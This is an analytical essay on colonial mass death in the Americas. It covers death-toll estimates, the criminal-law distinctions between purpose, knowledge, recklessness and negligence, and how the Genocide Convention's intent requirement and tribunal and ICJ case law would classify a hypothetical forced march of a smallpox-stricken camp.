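# Intent, foreseeability and culpable indifference in judging colonial mass death

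## Deaths of colonised peoples and the states of mind behind them

From the late fifteenth century, European conquest and settlement overseas caused many Indigenous populations to collapse. The largest loss was in the Americas after 1492. Soldiers and settlers killed many people outright, and others died of forced labour, expulsion and hunger, but on most accounts infectious disease killed the greatest number. Deaths from disease are hard to judge because a colonist could help spread an epidemic without wanting to or without knowing it, and written records seldom show that anyone planned one. The judgment therefore depends on what particular people intended, expected, risked or overlooked. Criminal law has exact terms for these distinctions.

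### The scale of the loss in the Americas

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and about 54.5 million died over the following century, a loss of 90 per cent. The middle half of the computed death tolls runs from 39.0 to 72.4 million. The team's article for general readers, republished by Informed Comment (2019), gives 56 million deaths, around a tenth of the world's population. In the paper, 56 million is the number of hectares of farmland that went out of use.

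Nobody counted the population of the Americas before contact. Colonial officials took their censuses after epidemics had already passed through. Scholars of the early and mid-twentieth century who used those censuses as a guide to 1492 therefore arrived at very low totals. Koch and colleagues instead gathered 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination, without judging which were better. Their figure for 1492, 60.5 million, is the middle of the resulting spread. Their figure for survivors rests on much less evidence. They found only seven regional estimates for the years 1600 to 1650, and none for Amazonia, so they took six million, the median of earlier estimates for the whole hemisphere, and subtracted it from the 1492 figure. The result measures the fall in population over a century, which lower birth rates deepened, so it is only loosely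 a count of deaths.

Later work leaves no serious doubt that the population collapsed, though the total remains uncertain. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, gives a range of 10 to 120 million for the population before contact, with recent estimates settling around 75 to 100 million, and puts the loss at 75 to 95 per cent. Even the lowest of these figures imply a fall of 7.5 million. Genetic evidence from Mexico, which does not rely on colonial records, also indicates a steep decline. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* used the DNA of 33 Indigenous people to estimate effective population size, roughly the number of people whose descendants would show the genetic variety seen today. It fell from about 94,000 some 42 generations ago to about 4,800 eight generations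 ago. The margins of error are wide, and effective size is always far below a head count, but the researchers think colonial contact is the most likely cause of the fall.

Two other findings affect the estimate less than they might seem to. Baldwin, in *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans*, describes radiocarbon research led by the archaeologist Robert Kelly, which indicates that North America's population rose and fell considerably before any European arrived. This makes the 1492 population a poor measure of a stable "original" one, but most recent estimates place only a few million of the hemisphere's people in North America. King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, re-examined the argument that forest regrowth on abandoned fields lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide.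 They found a gradual decline where an older ice core had shown a sudden dip around 1610. This is consistent with large-scale abandonment of land, though ice cores cannot provide a death toll.

Disease dominates the death count because several diseases came one after another. A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak in a population with no previous exposure to the disease and therefore no acquired immunity. Koch and colleagues note that such epidemics commonly kill around 30 per cent of a population, and that at least eight major diseases reached the Americas, including smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus. If each of eight diseases kills 30 per cent of those who survived the last, just under 6 per cent of the original population remains (0.7 to the eighth power). The Black Death, by comparison, was a single disease and killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europeans. Epidemics could therefore have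 caused most of the deaths, though not necessarily unaided, and scholars dispute how far war, enslavement and famine made the diseases deadlier. Collen and colleagues regard the share of deaths due to each pathogen as largely unknown.

Epidemics also often travelled ahead of the explorers, so some communities lost a large part of their people before any colonist had seen them. No colonist can have had a state of mind about those particular deaths, beyond caring or not caring in general what an expedition might bring with it. The 55 million deaths did not all result from one intention or one lack of intention, so it makes sense to ask about intent only for particular people and what they did.

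### Four states of mind in criminal law

Older US criminal statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, wrote the *Model Penal Code* as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.02 replaces the old words with four terms, in descending order of blame. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts 25 states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. The Code also considerably influenced the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

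Most continental European systems work with forms of *dolus*, the Latin term for intent. Finnin (2012), in *Mental Elements under Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, set the two vocabularies side by side, with the warning that neither tradition is uniform. For a death, the match is roughly this:

| Model Penal Code | What it takes | Nearest civil-law form |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the death is the person's conscious object | *Dolus directus* in the first degree |
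| Knowledge | The person is aware that the death is practically certain to follow | *Dolus directus* in the second degree |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | *Dolus eventualis* or conscious negligence |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Unconscious negligence |

A person acts with purpose when he wants a death, whether as a means or for its own sake. The Canadian Bar Association's *Translating intent and the concept of desire in international criminal law* distinguishes purpose from knowledge solely by whether the person desires the result. A person can desire a death in this sense without taking pleasure in it. For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires that the risk be unjustifiable, and that running it, or failing to see it, be a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable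 person would do in the same situation. A surgeon who knowingly risks a patient's life in a necessary operation is not reckless, because the risk is justified.

The four terms apply separately to each part of an offence. Someone can act purposely regarding a journey and recklessly regarding the deaths it causes, so saying that a colonist "acted intentionally" means little without specifying which result he intended.

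The two traditions do not match well in the third row. *Dolus eventualis* is the state of a person who foresees a result as possible and accepts it. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but lawyers disagree over whether it also requires anything like acceptance. Finnin reports that Antonio Cassese equated recklessness with *dolus eventualis*, while Albin Eser thought it closer to conscious negligence, in which a person sees the danger but does not accept the harm. Finnin herself thinks recklessness contains an element of will, though a weaker one than *dolus eventualis* does.

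Convictions can depend on whether a court accepts *dolus eventualis* as a sufficient state of mind. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated it as enough for murder, in a judgment excerpted by Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource. At the International Criminal Court, a pre-trial chamber accepted it in 2007 in Thomas Lubanga's case. In the later Katanga judgment, which Case Matrix Network also reproduces, the trial judges held that the court's statute does not cover awareness of "a mere likelihood or possibility".

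### One march, four officials

An invented case illustrates the differences. A thousand people live in a camp on good grazing land, and smallpox has broken out among them. A colonial official orders soldiers to march them in winter to a distant reserve. Three hundred people who would have lived had they stayed die on the way. The versions of this case differ only in what the official is thinking.

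(a) *He moves the camp in order to kill the people.* He is counting on the cold and the infection to kill them, so their deaths are his purpose. This would be true even if he bore them no hatred and wanted them dead only so that nobody could ever claim the land back, because their deaths would be his means to that end. One test for purpose is whether his plan would have failed if all thousand had arrived in good health, and this official's plan would have.

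(b) *He moves the camp to take its land, knowing that many will die.* A doctor has told him so and he believes it. This is knowledge. The deaths are a foreseen side effect, neither his end nor his means, and he would still have had all he wanted if everyone had survived. The Code sets different thresholds for knowing facts and knowing results. He counts as knowing that the camp is infected if he is aware of a high probability of it, unless he actually believes otherwise, so he cannot avoid that finding by declining to have the sick examined. But he counts as knowing that people will die only if he thinks it practically certain. If he thinks it merely likely, the case falls under version (c).

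(c) *He moves the camp to take its land, at a risk he has noticed.* He has heard of the sickness and realises that a winter march might spread it, but he gives the order anyway. Under the Code this is recklessness, since a wish for grazing land hardly justifies the danger. In civil law systems, the result depends on his attitude to the risk. If he thinks "if they die, they die", he has accepted the deaths, and that is *dolus eventualis*. If he persuades himself that the cold will stop the infection, he may be guilty only of conscious negligence. On the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, an official who accepted the deaths could be guilty of murder. On the reading in Katanga, he would lack the intent that the court's statute normally requires.

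(d) *He moves the camp to take its land without thinking of disease.* This is negligence if the epidemic was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in his position, knowing what he knew, would have seen the danger. That is easy to establish here because the smallpox in the camp is visible. If the infection had shown no signs, or if nobody at that time and place had understood that moving the sick could spread it, he would not be negligent about the epidemic, however wrong it was to take the land.

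### Where indifference fits

Culpable indifference is giving other people's lives so little weight that the prospect of their deaths does not change what one does. It should not be added as a fifth kind of culpability to the four in section 2.02, which are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Those four describe whether a person aims at a result, expects it, sees it as a risk or fails to see the risk, whereas indifference concerns what the person cares about and can go with several degrees of foresight.

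The official in version (b) is the plainest example, since he foresees the deaths and they make no difference to him. The official in (c) may also be indifferent, or he may be worried about the deaths but have misjudged the odds. The official in (d) never considers that people might die, so we have to ask what he would have done if he had. Suppose he receives a message on the second day that the marchers are dying. One official might halt the column and send for food and a doctor, while another might read the message and go back to his maps. Both were negligent when they gave the order, but only the second was indifferent, and after he reads the message his state of mind is no longer negligence.

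An official can kill on purpose and still be indifferent to his victims. If he kills to clear a title to land, with no ill will toward the people on it, he gives their lives no more weight than he would give to trees. An official can also know that people will die without being indifferent to them. If the camp's only well were poisoned, he might order the march, certain that some would die, because more would die if they stayed. He knows what the man in (b) knows, but he acts to save lives. So proof that a colonist foresaw deaths does not settle whether he was indifferent to them, or vice versa. Whether indifference deserves less blame than hostility is a separate moral question.

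### Cause, state of mind and label

Arguments about colonial deaths often fail to separate who caused them, what those people had in mind, and which word fits. Shortly after the 2019 estimate appeared, the historian Dagomar Degroot wrote on Historical Climatology, a website about past climates, that the "Great Dying" was "really more of a 'Great Killing'", because many colonisers played a deliberate role. The term "Great Killing" implies that people caused the deaths and suggests that they intended them. Someone could accept that colonisers caused a large share of the deaths and still doubt that they intended most of them.

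The official's order is a cause of the three hundred deaths in all four versions of the march, so establishing the cause does not show what his state of mind was. Conversely, an official might long for a people's destruction but have no part in causing it, because traders had carried smallpox to them the year before he arrived.

Deaths from a virus can also have a human cause. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* reports that deaths after first contact with isolated Amazonian groups can be kept low if the contact team supplies medical treatment and food for long enough. Where colonists could have given such help but withheld it, both the infection and the neglect may have caused the deaths. Under the Code, however, an omission with no accompanying act can ground criminal liability only if the offence expressly covers it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act.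 Medical evidence cannot establish whether a colonial government owed such a duty to people whose land it had taken.

Someone may be to blame even when most of the victims died of disease, because people can spread a disease on purpose or let it spread unchecked. The death of nine in ten people does not show that anyone wanted them dead. Even if a court would refuse to call an episode genocide, the officials involved may have been guilty of murder, or of something that the law of their day had no name for.

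The choice of word depends on the definition in use as well as the facts about cause and state of mind. "Extermination" and "Great Dying" have no single agreed test in ordinary speech. Genocide has one in law, which the German jurist Ambos describes as a double mental element: intent as to the underlying acts, such as killing, and a further intent to destroy the group. The same three hundred people die on the same road in both versions, but under the courts' prevailing reading, the official in version (a) could meet that test and the official in version (b) would not.

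## What the Genocide Convention requires a perpetrator to intend

Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) sets the double test that separates the official in version (a) from the official in version (b). Under Article II, a person commits genocide if he does any of five acts with intent "to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Lawyers call the state of mind behind the act itself general intent, and the further intent to destroy the group specific intent, or *dolus specialis*. A prosecutor has to prove both. Someone who kills in order to wipe out a people can commit genocide even if the people survives.

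### The five acts

| Clause | Act | What the act itself requires |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Killing members of the group | Deaths that the perpetrator causes intentionally |
| (b) | Causing them serious bodily or mental harm | Harm that the perpetrator causes intentionally |
| (c) | Inflicting destructive conditions of life | Conditions that the perpetrator imposes deliberately, whether or not anyone dies |
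| (d) | Imposing measures against births | Measures that the perpetrator intends to prevent births within the group |
| (e) | Transferring children to another group | A forcible transfer that the perpetrator carries out intentionally |

Culpable indifference can supply the general intent for genocide by killing, though not the specific intent. *Elements of Genocide*, an essay on the legal analysis website Just Security, traces how the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave "killing" in Article II the same mental element as murder, and accepted *dolus eventualis* for murder. Under that standard, the judges explained in the case of Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb municipal leader, someone who endangers life with "manifest indifference to the value of human life" can be guilty of intentional homicide.

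The people who carry out the killing may not be the ones who intend to destroy the group. Just Security gives the example of soldiers who shell a town under orders, not caring whom they hit, while their superiors intend the shelling to destroy the group that lives there. Similarly, an indifferent soldier's killings in a colony could form part of a genocide, but only if someone above him intended to destroy the group.

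### Conditions of life

Clause (c) comes closest to describing death by disease and deprivation. It covers living conditions "calculated to bring about" a group's physical destruction. The Rwanda tribunal took this to mean methods that kill slowly. In the judgment on Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana, which Case Matrix Network excerpts, the judges gave as examples excessive work and a lack of proper housing, clothing, hygiene and medical care.

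The idea of killing members of a group through the conditions imposed on them was present from the start of the drafting. JTA's *Issues Draft of Genocide Resolution to Prevent Murder of Racial Religious Groups*, a news report on the first UN draft, lists starvation and imprisonment in concentration camps among the ways of making death inevitable. In April 1948 a committee of seven states took over the text. A United Nations paper from that month records a Lebanese proposal about placing members of a group in conditions calculated to make them die. The committee's finished draft used the phrase "aimed at causing their deaths" instead.

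The draft then went to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, where the British delegate, Fitzmaurice, wanted the clause to read "intended and likely to cause". According to the United Nations record of 22 October 1948, he did not want the list to include minor acts unlikely to destroy a group physically. By the next morning the Belgian and Soviet delegates had agreed on "calculated to bring about". The United Nations' *Eighty-Second Meeting* (1948) records that Fitzmaurice was satisfied and offered to withdraw his wording, and that the committee adopted the new text by 23 votes to 7, with 7 abstentions.

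Nobody at that meeting explained what "calculated" meant. In legal English it can mean "planned", but also merely "likely", as in a label "calculated to deceive". Fitzmaurice's willingness to give up "intended and likely" suggests that he thought the new word covered both. The French text also changed, from *faites pour*, "made to", to *devant*, which can mean "bound to". Specific intent was still required after both changes, because the opening words of Article II govern all five clauses. When the Egyptian delegate complained that "deliberate" merely repeated those opening words, the Belgian delegate, Kaeckenbeeck, answered that in this clause the word referred to creating the conditions. A person therefore has to create the conditions deliberately and also intend to destroy the group.

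The tribunals have considered likelihood as well as intention. In the case of Radoslav Brđanin, another Bosnian Serb leader, the judges had no direct evidence of the purpose of the conditions in detention camps. They asked how likely the conditions were to destroy part of the group, given their nature, how long they lasted and who the prisoners were. According to Case Matrix Network, it is still an open question whether "calculated" adds anything to the specific intent. Its *Art. 6(c) Conditions of life* notes that the International Criminal Court also requires the conduct to form part of "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group, or to be capable of destroying the group by itself.

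The drafters also decided that driving people off their land is not in itself genocide. Syria proposed adding a clause on forcing members of a group to abandon their homes. Yugoslavia supported it, citing a region where the Nazis had dispersed a Slav majority to make way for Germans. The committee rejected the proposal by 29 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Egypt's delegate explained afterwards that he had abstained because such acts create displaced persons and do not destroy a group. The judges in Stakić relied on the committee's vote when they held that expelling a group is not enough unless it is accompanied by methods intended to destroy the group physically. For colonial removals, what officials intended to happen to people on the road and at the destination matters more than the order to leave.

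### "In whole or in part"

The Genocide Convention's reference to destroying a group describes what the perpetrator intends, not how many people die, so an attempt to destroy a people can be genocide even if it kills few of them.

Almost any killing of several people literally destroys "part" of a group, so courts require more. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, wrote in 1996 that the perpetrator must intend to destroy at least a substantial part. The appeals judges in the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, adopted the same test in 2004. They considered the size of the part, its importance to the whole group, and how far the perpetrators' power reached. They found that the Muslims of Srebrenica, about forty thousand people, were a substantial part of the Bosnian Muslims.

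Travis goes further in *Ethnic Cleansing and Genocidal Intent*. He would ask whether a campaign left the group without a viable homeland in the locality, even if most of its members fled and survived. He believes international courts have been moving towards this view and that it explains several recent findings of genocide. The record is mixed, though. Trial chambers of the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić of genocide at Srebrenica, but acquitted both of genocide in the other Bosnian municipalities, where there had also been large-scale killing and expulsion.

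### "As such", and the difference between intent and motive

The drafters never agreed on the meaning of "as such". Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, traces the dispute through the meeting records. The seven-state committee's draft required a perpetrator to destroy a group "on grounds of" its members' nationality, race, religion or political opinion. In the Sixth Committee, Venezuela proposed replacing that list with "as such", arguing that the guilty could use a list of motives to escape the charge. New Zealand's delegate worried that, without listed motives, bombing in a total war might count as genocide. Venezuela's wording passed by 27 votes to 22, with 2 abstentions.

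The states that voted for the phrase "as such" disagreed about what it meant. France and Haiti supported it on the understanding that it kept some reference to motive, while Brazil supported it because it left motive out. Siam's delegate observed that it could mean either "because the group is" a national or racial one, or "in that" it is one. At the committee's next meeting, on 19 October, Uruguay asked for a working group to resolve the competing interpretations, but the committee refused.

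Courts have since separated intent from motive. Greenawalt illustrates the difference with an example from a criminal law textbook, in which a burglar intends to take money from a house and his motive is to pay his debts. Likewise, an official who destroys a people to get its land intends the destruction, and his motive is to get the land. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held in 2001 that a wish for profit or power does not rule out genocidal intent. The Rwanda tribunal's appeals chamber added in 2004, in the case of Eliézer Niyitegeka, that "as such" does not mean "solely because of" membership in the group. Hatred is therefore not an element of the crime. Perpetrators who say they only wanted the land have a defence if the group's destruction was a side effect of taking it, but not if they destroyed the group in order to take it.

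### How the tribunals settled on purpose

The two tribunals' statutes copy Article II word for word, so their judgments are interpretations of the Convention's own text.

In September 1998 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the senior official of a commune where attackers had killed at least two thousand Tutsi. The judges reasoned that each killing in a genocide serves a further goal, the destruction of the victim's group. They conceded that intent is hard to determine and allowed it to be deduced from the general context, including other people's acts against the same group. The judgment is not wholly consistent, because in one sentence the judges wrote that an offender is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy the group, which describes knowledge or negligence. This inconsistency made little difference to Akayesu's own case, since he had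 publicly called for the extermination of Tutsi.

Goran Jelisić's case tested whether an accused can be guilty of genocide if he knows that his acts will destroy a group but does not seek its destruction. Jelisić killed prisoners at a camp in Brčko, in Bosnia, and called himself the "Serb Adolf". The prosecution argued that knowledge was enough. The trial judges disagreed, citing Akayesu, and acquitted him of genocide in 1999. They thought that he had killed arbitrarily, since he had also let some prisoners go. In 2001 the appeal judges held that the acquittal was an error, because the evidence could have supported a conviction, but they declined to order a new trial. They confirmed that the perpetrator must seek to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Jelisić was by then serving forty years for other crimes.

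The trial judges in Krstić, also in 2001, gave a more cautious reason. Some commentators would extend genocide to acts whose foreseeable consequence is a group's destruction, but the judges were unsure whether customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, had gone that far by the time of the Srebrenica massacre in 1995. They therefore kept to acts whose goal is destruction, a reading they also found in the Convention's drafting history, and convicted Krstić of genocide. In 2004 the appeals judges reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting genocide and his sentence from 46 years to 35. He had known that the army's main staff intended to kill the men of Srebrenica and had let them use his troops, but knowledge alone did not prove that he shared their intent.

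### Greenawalt's case for knowledge

Greenawalt published his argument before the judgments in Jelisić and Krstić. He proposes that a person who commits one of the five acts should be guilty of genocide if he acts in furtherance of a campaign that targets members of a protected group and knows that the campaign's goal or "manifest effect" is the group's destruction in whole or in part. The person would not need to want that result.

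This test would cover two sorts of perpetrator: subordinates, and people with some aim other than destruction. To illustrate the first, Greenawalt imagines Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, as the head of a camp instead, killing whichever prisoners arrived. He would know that he was helping to destroy a people, but his duties would require no particular attitude towards them. The second sort may have been at work in Paraguay, where as many as half of the Northern Aché, an Indigenous people, were killed between 1962 and 1972 in an effort to free their territory for economic development. Paraguay's defence minister admitted that there were victims and victimisers but denied any "intent" to destroy. Greenawalt doubts that a court could reliably distinguish between targeting the Aché as an obstacle to development and clearing the land with "a discriminatory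 indifference to Ache lives".

Greenawalt argues that the delegates confused intent with motive and left open whether knowledge is enough. The first UN draft spoke of "the purpose of destroying" a group, and its commentary justified that strict definition as a way to keep the idea of genocide from expanding indefinitely. The final text uses "intent", a word that in common-law systems had often covered results a person merely knew would follow. This history shows that the text permits a knowledge test, but it gives judges little reason to prefer one. His case for the test therefore depends mainly on the Convention's aim of protecting groups from destruction, whatever the perpetrators' reasons.

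Critics of a wide test of intent have long feared that it would turn ordinary warfare into genocide. Greenawalt responds with three limits: the campaign must select its victims by group, it must seriously threaten the survival of the group or a clearly defined segment of it, and the underlying act must already be criminal. He finds support for the selection requirement in the Convention's context and in phrases such as "members of the group", though he admits that it does not follow from the word "intent". These limits make his test much narrower than one that requires only knowledge that a people would die out. Colonists who brought smallpox with them while trading or settling would fall outside it, even if they realised what was happening, because they had not singled out victims.

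Another objection is that crimes against humanity already cover these perpetrators. Greenawalt replies that those crimes do not require the accused to know anything about a group's survival, and that this knowledge is what makes genocide distinctive. Krstić suggests a different answer to his worry about subordinates, since a person who knowingly helps a genocide can receive a long sentence as an accomplice. Greenawalt had anticipated this solution and thought it contorted, because a soldier who did the killing himself would be guilty only as an accomplice to the superior who ordered it. Ambos later proposed that knowledge should be enough for low-level perpetrators, while those in charge would still need purpose. This would change little in how colonial governors are judged, because they were usually in charge.

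### Extermination and foreseen death

Extermination is a crime against humanity that requires the accused to take part in large-scale killing, within a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and to know of the attack. He need not intend to destroy a group, and the victims need not belong to a protected group. Unlike genocide by conditions of life, extermination requires actual deaths. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, the Rwanda tribunal gave examples that resemble events in the colonial record. They include, as quoted by Case Matrix Network, imprisoning many people without the necessities of life and "introducing a deadly virus into a population and preventing medical care".

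Tribunals have disagreed over how much a person must foresee. The judges in Kayishema and Ruzindana said in 1999 that recklessness or even gross negligence about the deaths could be enough. The trial judges in Stakić rejected both in 2003 as too weak for so grave a crime, but accepted *dolus eventualis*. A court in Cambodia set a stricter standard in a case that resembles the march from the camp. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge emptied Phnom Penh on foot, and many people died on the roads of exhaustion, hunger and illness. A trial chamber convicted two surviving leaders of extermination, but the court's highest chamber reversed that finding in 2016. It ruled that extermination requires a direct intent to kill on a large scale, and that awareness that people will probably die is not enough. The leaders remained guilty of murder, for which the chamber accepted *dolus eventualis*.

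Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's general rule is that a person intends a consequence if he "means to cause" it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This covers purpose and knowledge but excludes *dolus eventualis*. The rule applies "unless otherwise provided", and nothing in the statute expressly gives genocide a different standard. Greenawalt therefore thought the rule might apply to genocide, although he recognised that a court might find a different standard in the crime's history. For extermination, Article 30 covers an official who is certain that people will die. But the statute's definition of extermination mentions depriving people of food and medicine in a way "calculated" to destroy part of a population, and the meaning of that word is as uncertain here as it is in Article II(c).

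### Acts before 1948

The Convention cannot make anyone liable for colonial deaths of the eighteenth or nineteenth century. It came into force in January 1951, and a treaty does not bind a state for earlier acts unless its parties intended that. The preamble's recognition that genocide has inflicted great losses "at all periods of history" imposes no duties for past acts. The Rome Statute covers only crimes committed since July 2002. Courts have punished some acts from before 1948. Israel tried Eichmann in 1961 under a 1950 law modelled partly on the Convention, and his judges reasoned that the Convention had confirmed a crime which international law already recognised. But they applied that reasoning to acts of the 1940s and to a living defendant.

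Historians can still use Article II as a standard, and many do. When they say that an episode meets the definition, they mean that someone committed one of the five acts with the required intent. This does not imply that the person broke a law in force at the time, or that a court would convict on the surviving evidence, since a historian may accept a conclusion as probable where a judge needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Historians can infer little about blame from an episode's failure to meet the definition. The definition also reflects choices made in 1948. The Sixth Committee refused to count expulsion and left out cultural genocide, so their absence from the definition does not show that they were lesser wrongs.

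### The camp under both crimes

Suppose that the thousand people in the camp are all the members of a small people, and that the march is part of a wider policy of clearing the region. That policy would meet the requirement that extermination be part of an attack on civilians.

The official in version (a) wants the people dead so that nobody can claim the land back. He is guilty of genocide because he killed members of the group and sought its destruction, and his economic motive is no defence. He is also guilty of extermination. If the camp were one of a hundred belonging to a large nation, and he wanted only that camp destroyed, the genocide charge might fail because a thousand people would not be a substantial part of the nation, but the extermination charge would still stand. A captain who led the column, knowing the plan but not sharing its aim, would be an accomplice to genocide under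 Krstić and a full perpetrator under Greenawalt's test.

The official in version (b) is certain that many will die, but their deaths do not serve his aims. He has the general intent for killing but not the specific intent for genocide, so on the tribunals' reading he has not committed genocide. He might be guilty of it under Greenawalt's test. A court applying that test would ask whether he knew that the losses would threaten the people's survival, and whether he had selected the victims by group. If he would have waited until spring to move a camp of settlers, that would be evidence of selection. Extermination fits his conduct better, because Article 30 treats his certainty as intent, though his lawyers could argue that he never "calculated" the conditions to kill.

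In version (c) the official sees a risk and accepts it. He is not guilty of genocide under either test. He would be guilty of extermination under the approach in Stakić, but not at the Cambodian court or under Article 30. If he had persuaded himself that the cold would stop the infection, he would be guilty of it only under the early recklessness standard in Kayishema and Ruzindana.

The official in version (d) gave no thought to disease, so he would be guilty of neither crime unless a court revived gross negligence as a standard. He could still be guilty of forcible transfer, another crime against humanity in the Rome Statute, which requires no deaths.

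## How the International Court of Justice infers intent

The four officials who ordered the march are easy to tell apart because the example states what each was thinking. A court usually has only the order, the deaths, and whatever else the officials did or said. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, has had to reason from such evidence in three genocide cases. It hears disputes between states and cannot convict anyone. It decides whether a state is responsible for what its army, police and other organs did, and it looks for the state's intent in their conduct. On 19 November 2026 it held for the first time that a state had committed genocide.

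### The standard of proof and the rule of inference

The Court finds a state responsible for genocide only on "fully conclusive" evidence. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), a two-part post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that in the earlier genocide cases this standard was indistinguishable in practice from "beyond a reasonable doubt". The judges avoided that phrase, he writes, because it belongs to criminal trials.

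When no plan or order on record reveals the intent, the claimant may rely on a pattern of conduct, but intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference from it. A judge who thinks genocide is the most likely explanation must still reject the claim if another explanation is reasonable. That other explanation must account for the evidence as a whole, so a state cannot defeat the claim by naming an aim that fits only a few of the facts. Daily Maverick's *Rohingya ruling is no rehearsal for Gaza* (2026), a commentary published shortly before that year's judgment, argues that the rule should be demanding because the accusation is exceptionally grave and genocide should stay distinct from other international crimes.

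The Court applied the rule in Bosnia v. Serbia (2007) and Croatia v. Serbia (2015), and neither claimant proved that Serbia had committed genocide. The law firm Akin summarises the outcomes in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). In the Bosnian case, the judges found that the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995 but could not attribute its conduct to Serbia. They held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal in punishing it. In the Croatian case, they found that both sides had committed serious crimes, including killings, but that neither had proved the other's specific intent, so they dismissed Croatia's claim and Serbia's counter-claim.

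Attributing acts to the state would also be difficult in many colonial cases. If settlers or traders acted on their own, a claim against the colonial state could fail even if their intent was clear.

### The case of the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in mostly Buddhist Myanmar. About 815,000 of them lived in northern Rakhine State before the army's 2017 campaign. *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), by the law firm Aceris Law, describes long-standing rules that limited their citizenship, movement, livelihoods, food, healthcare, marriages and births. On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security posts. The army began what it called clearance operations the same day.

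The judges found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, but they did not fix a total. They also cited estimates that up to 2,109 children under five died, and found that 392 villages had been partly or completely burned, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). Soldiers raped women and girls on a large scale. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the security forces fired on groups of them and sank or overturned their boats. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* quotes a further finding that Myanmar destroyed villages and farmland in an organised way, built security bases there and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle the land.

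The Gambia, a West African state that had suffered no injury, brought the case in 2019. Nine judges found that Myanmar had committed genocide and six disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court’s ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government cited the split vote when it called the ruling unfair.

Myanmar had refused to let United Nations investigators in, so much of the evidence came from survivors abroad. The UN's fact-finding mission held 1,294 interviews. The judges relied on the mission's account of events if they could check it against satellite images and other statements, but they gave no weight to its view that the events amounted to genocide. Where Myanmar controlled the evidence and had not cooperated, the judges allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", though The Gambia still had the burden of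 proof.

### Why the judges rejected other explanations

The judges first established what the soldiers had done and then asked what could explain it. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists the factors they weighed: the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, how systematic the campaign was, and acts that struck at the group's foundations, such as sexual violence and attacks on children. The context included discriminatory laws and a network of Facebook accounts that the military organised to spread hostility towards the Rohingya.

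Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents, and the judges accepted that the armed group had attacked its forces. But the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said that executing men and boys, targeting babies, methodically burning villages and attacking fleeing civilians were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations".

The judges also considered whether the army had wanted only to drive the Rohingya out, but found no sign of a plan to transfer or evacuate them. An army with that aim would also have had no obvious reason to sink their boats. The judges then considered whether the army had meant to punish the population for the insurgents' attacks, but concluded that its methods "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population", pointing to the number of victims and the brutality towards women and children.

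Myanmar also argued that it could have killed many more Rohingya but did not, and the judges dismissed the argument. Ten thousand deaths are a little over 1 per cent of the 815,000 people in northern Rakhine, but the judges were asking what the army intended for all 815,000. They considered that group a substantial part of the Rohingya on numbers alone. How the soldiers treated the people within their reach was better evidence of that intent than the share who died.

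### Intent alongside other aims

The Court stated expressly that a state can intend to destroy a group while also pursuing a military or security aim. As Milanovic explains, the "only reasonable inference" test does not require the perpetrator to act only with genocidal intent. The word "only" limits the conclusions a judge may reasonably draw, and a judge may reasonably conclude that a perpetrator had two aims at once. William Schabas, a scholar of genocide, says in The Insider's *UN court ruling on genocide in Myanmar could complicate Israel’s defense* that a state does not answer the charge by claiming to have acted in self-defence or to fight terrorism.

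A colonial official's wish for land is therefore not an alternative explanation on its own, because he may also intend to destroy the people who live there, as the official in version (a) does. A claimant has to exclude the possibility that he wanted the land without intending to destroy anyone.

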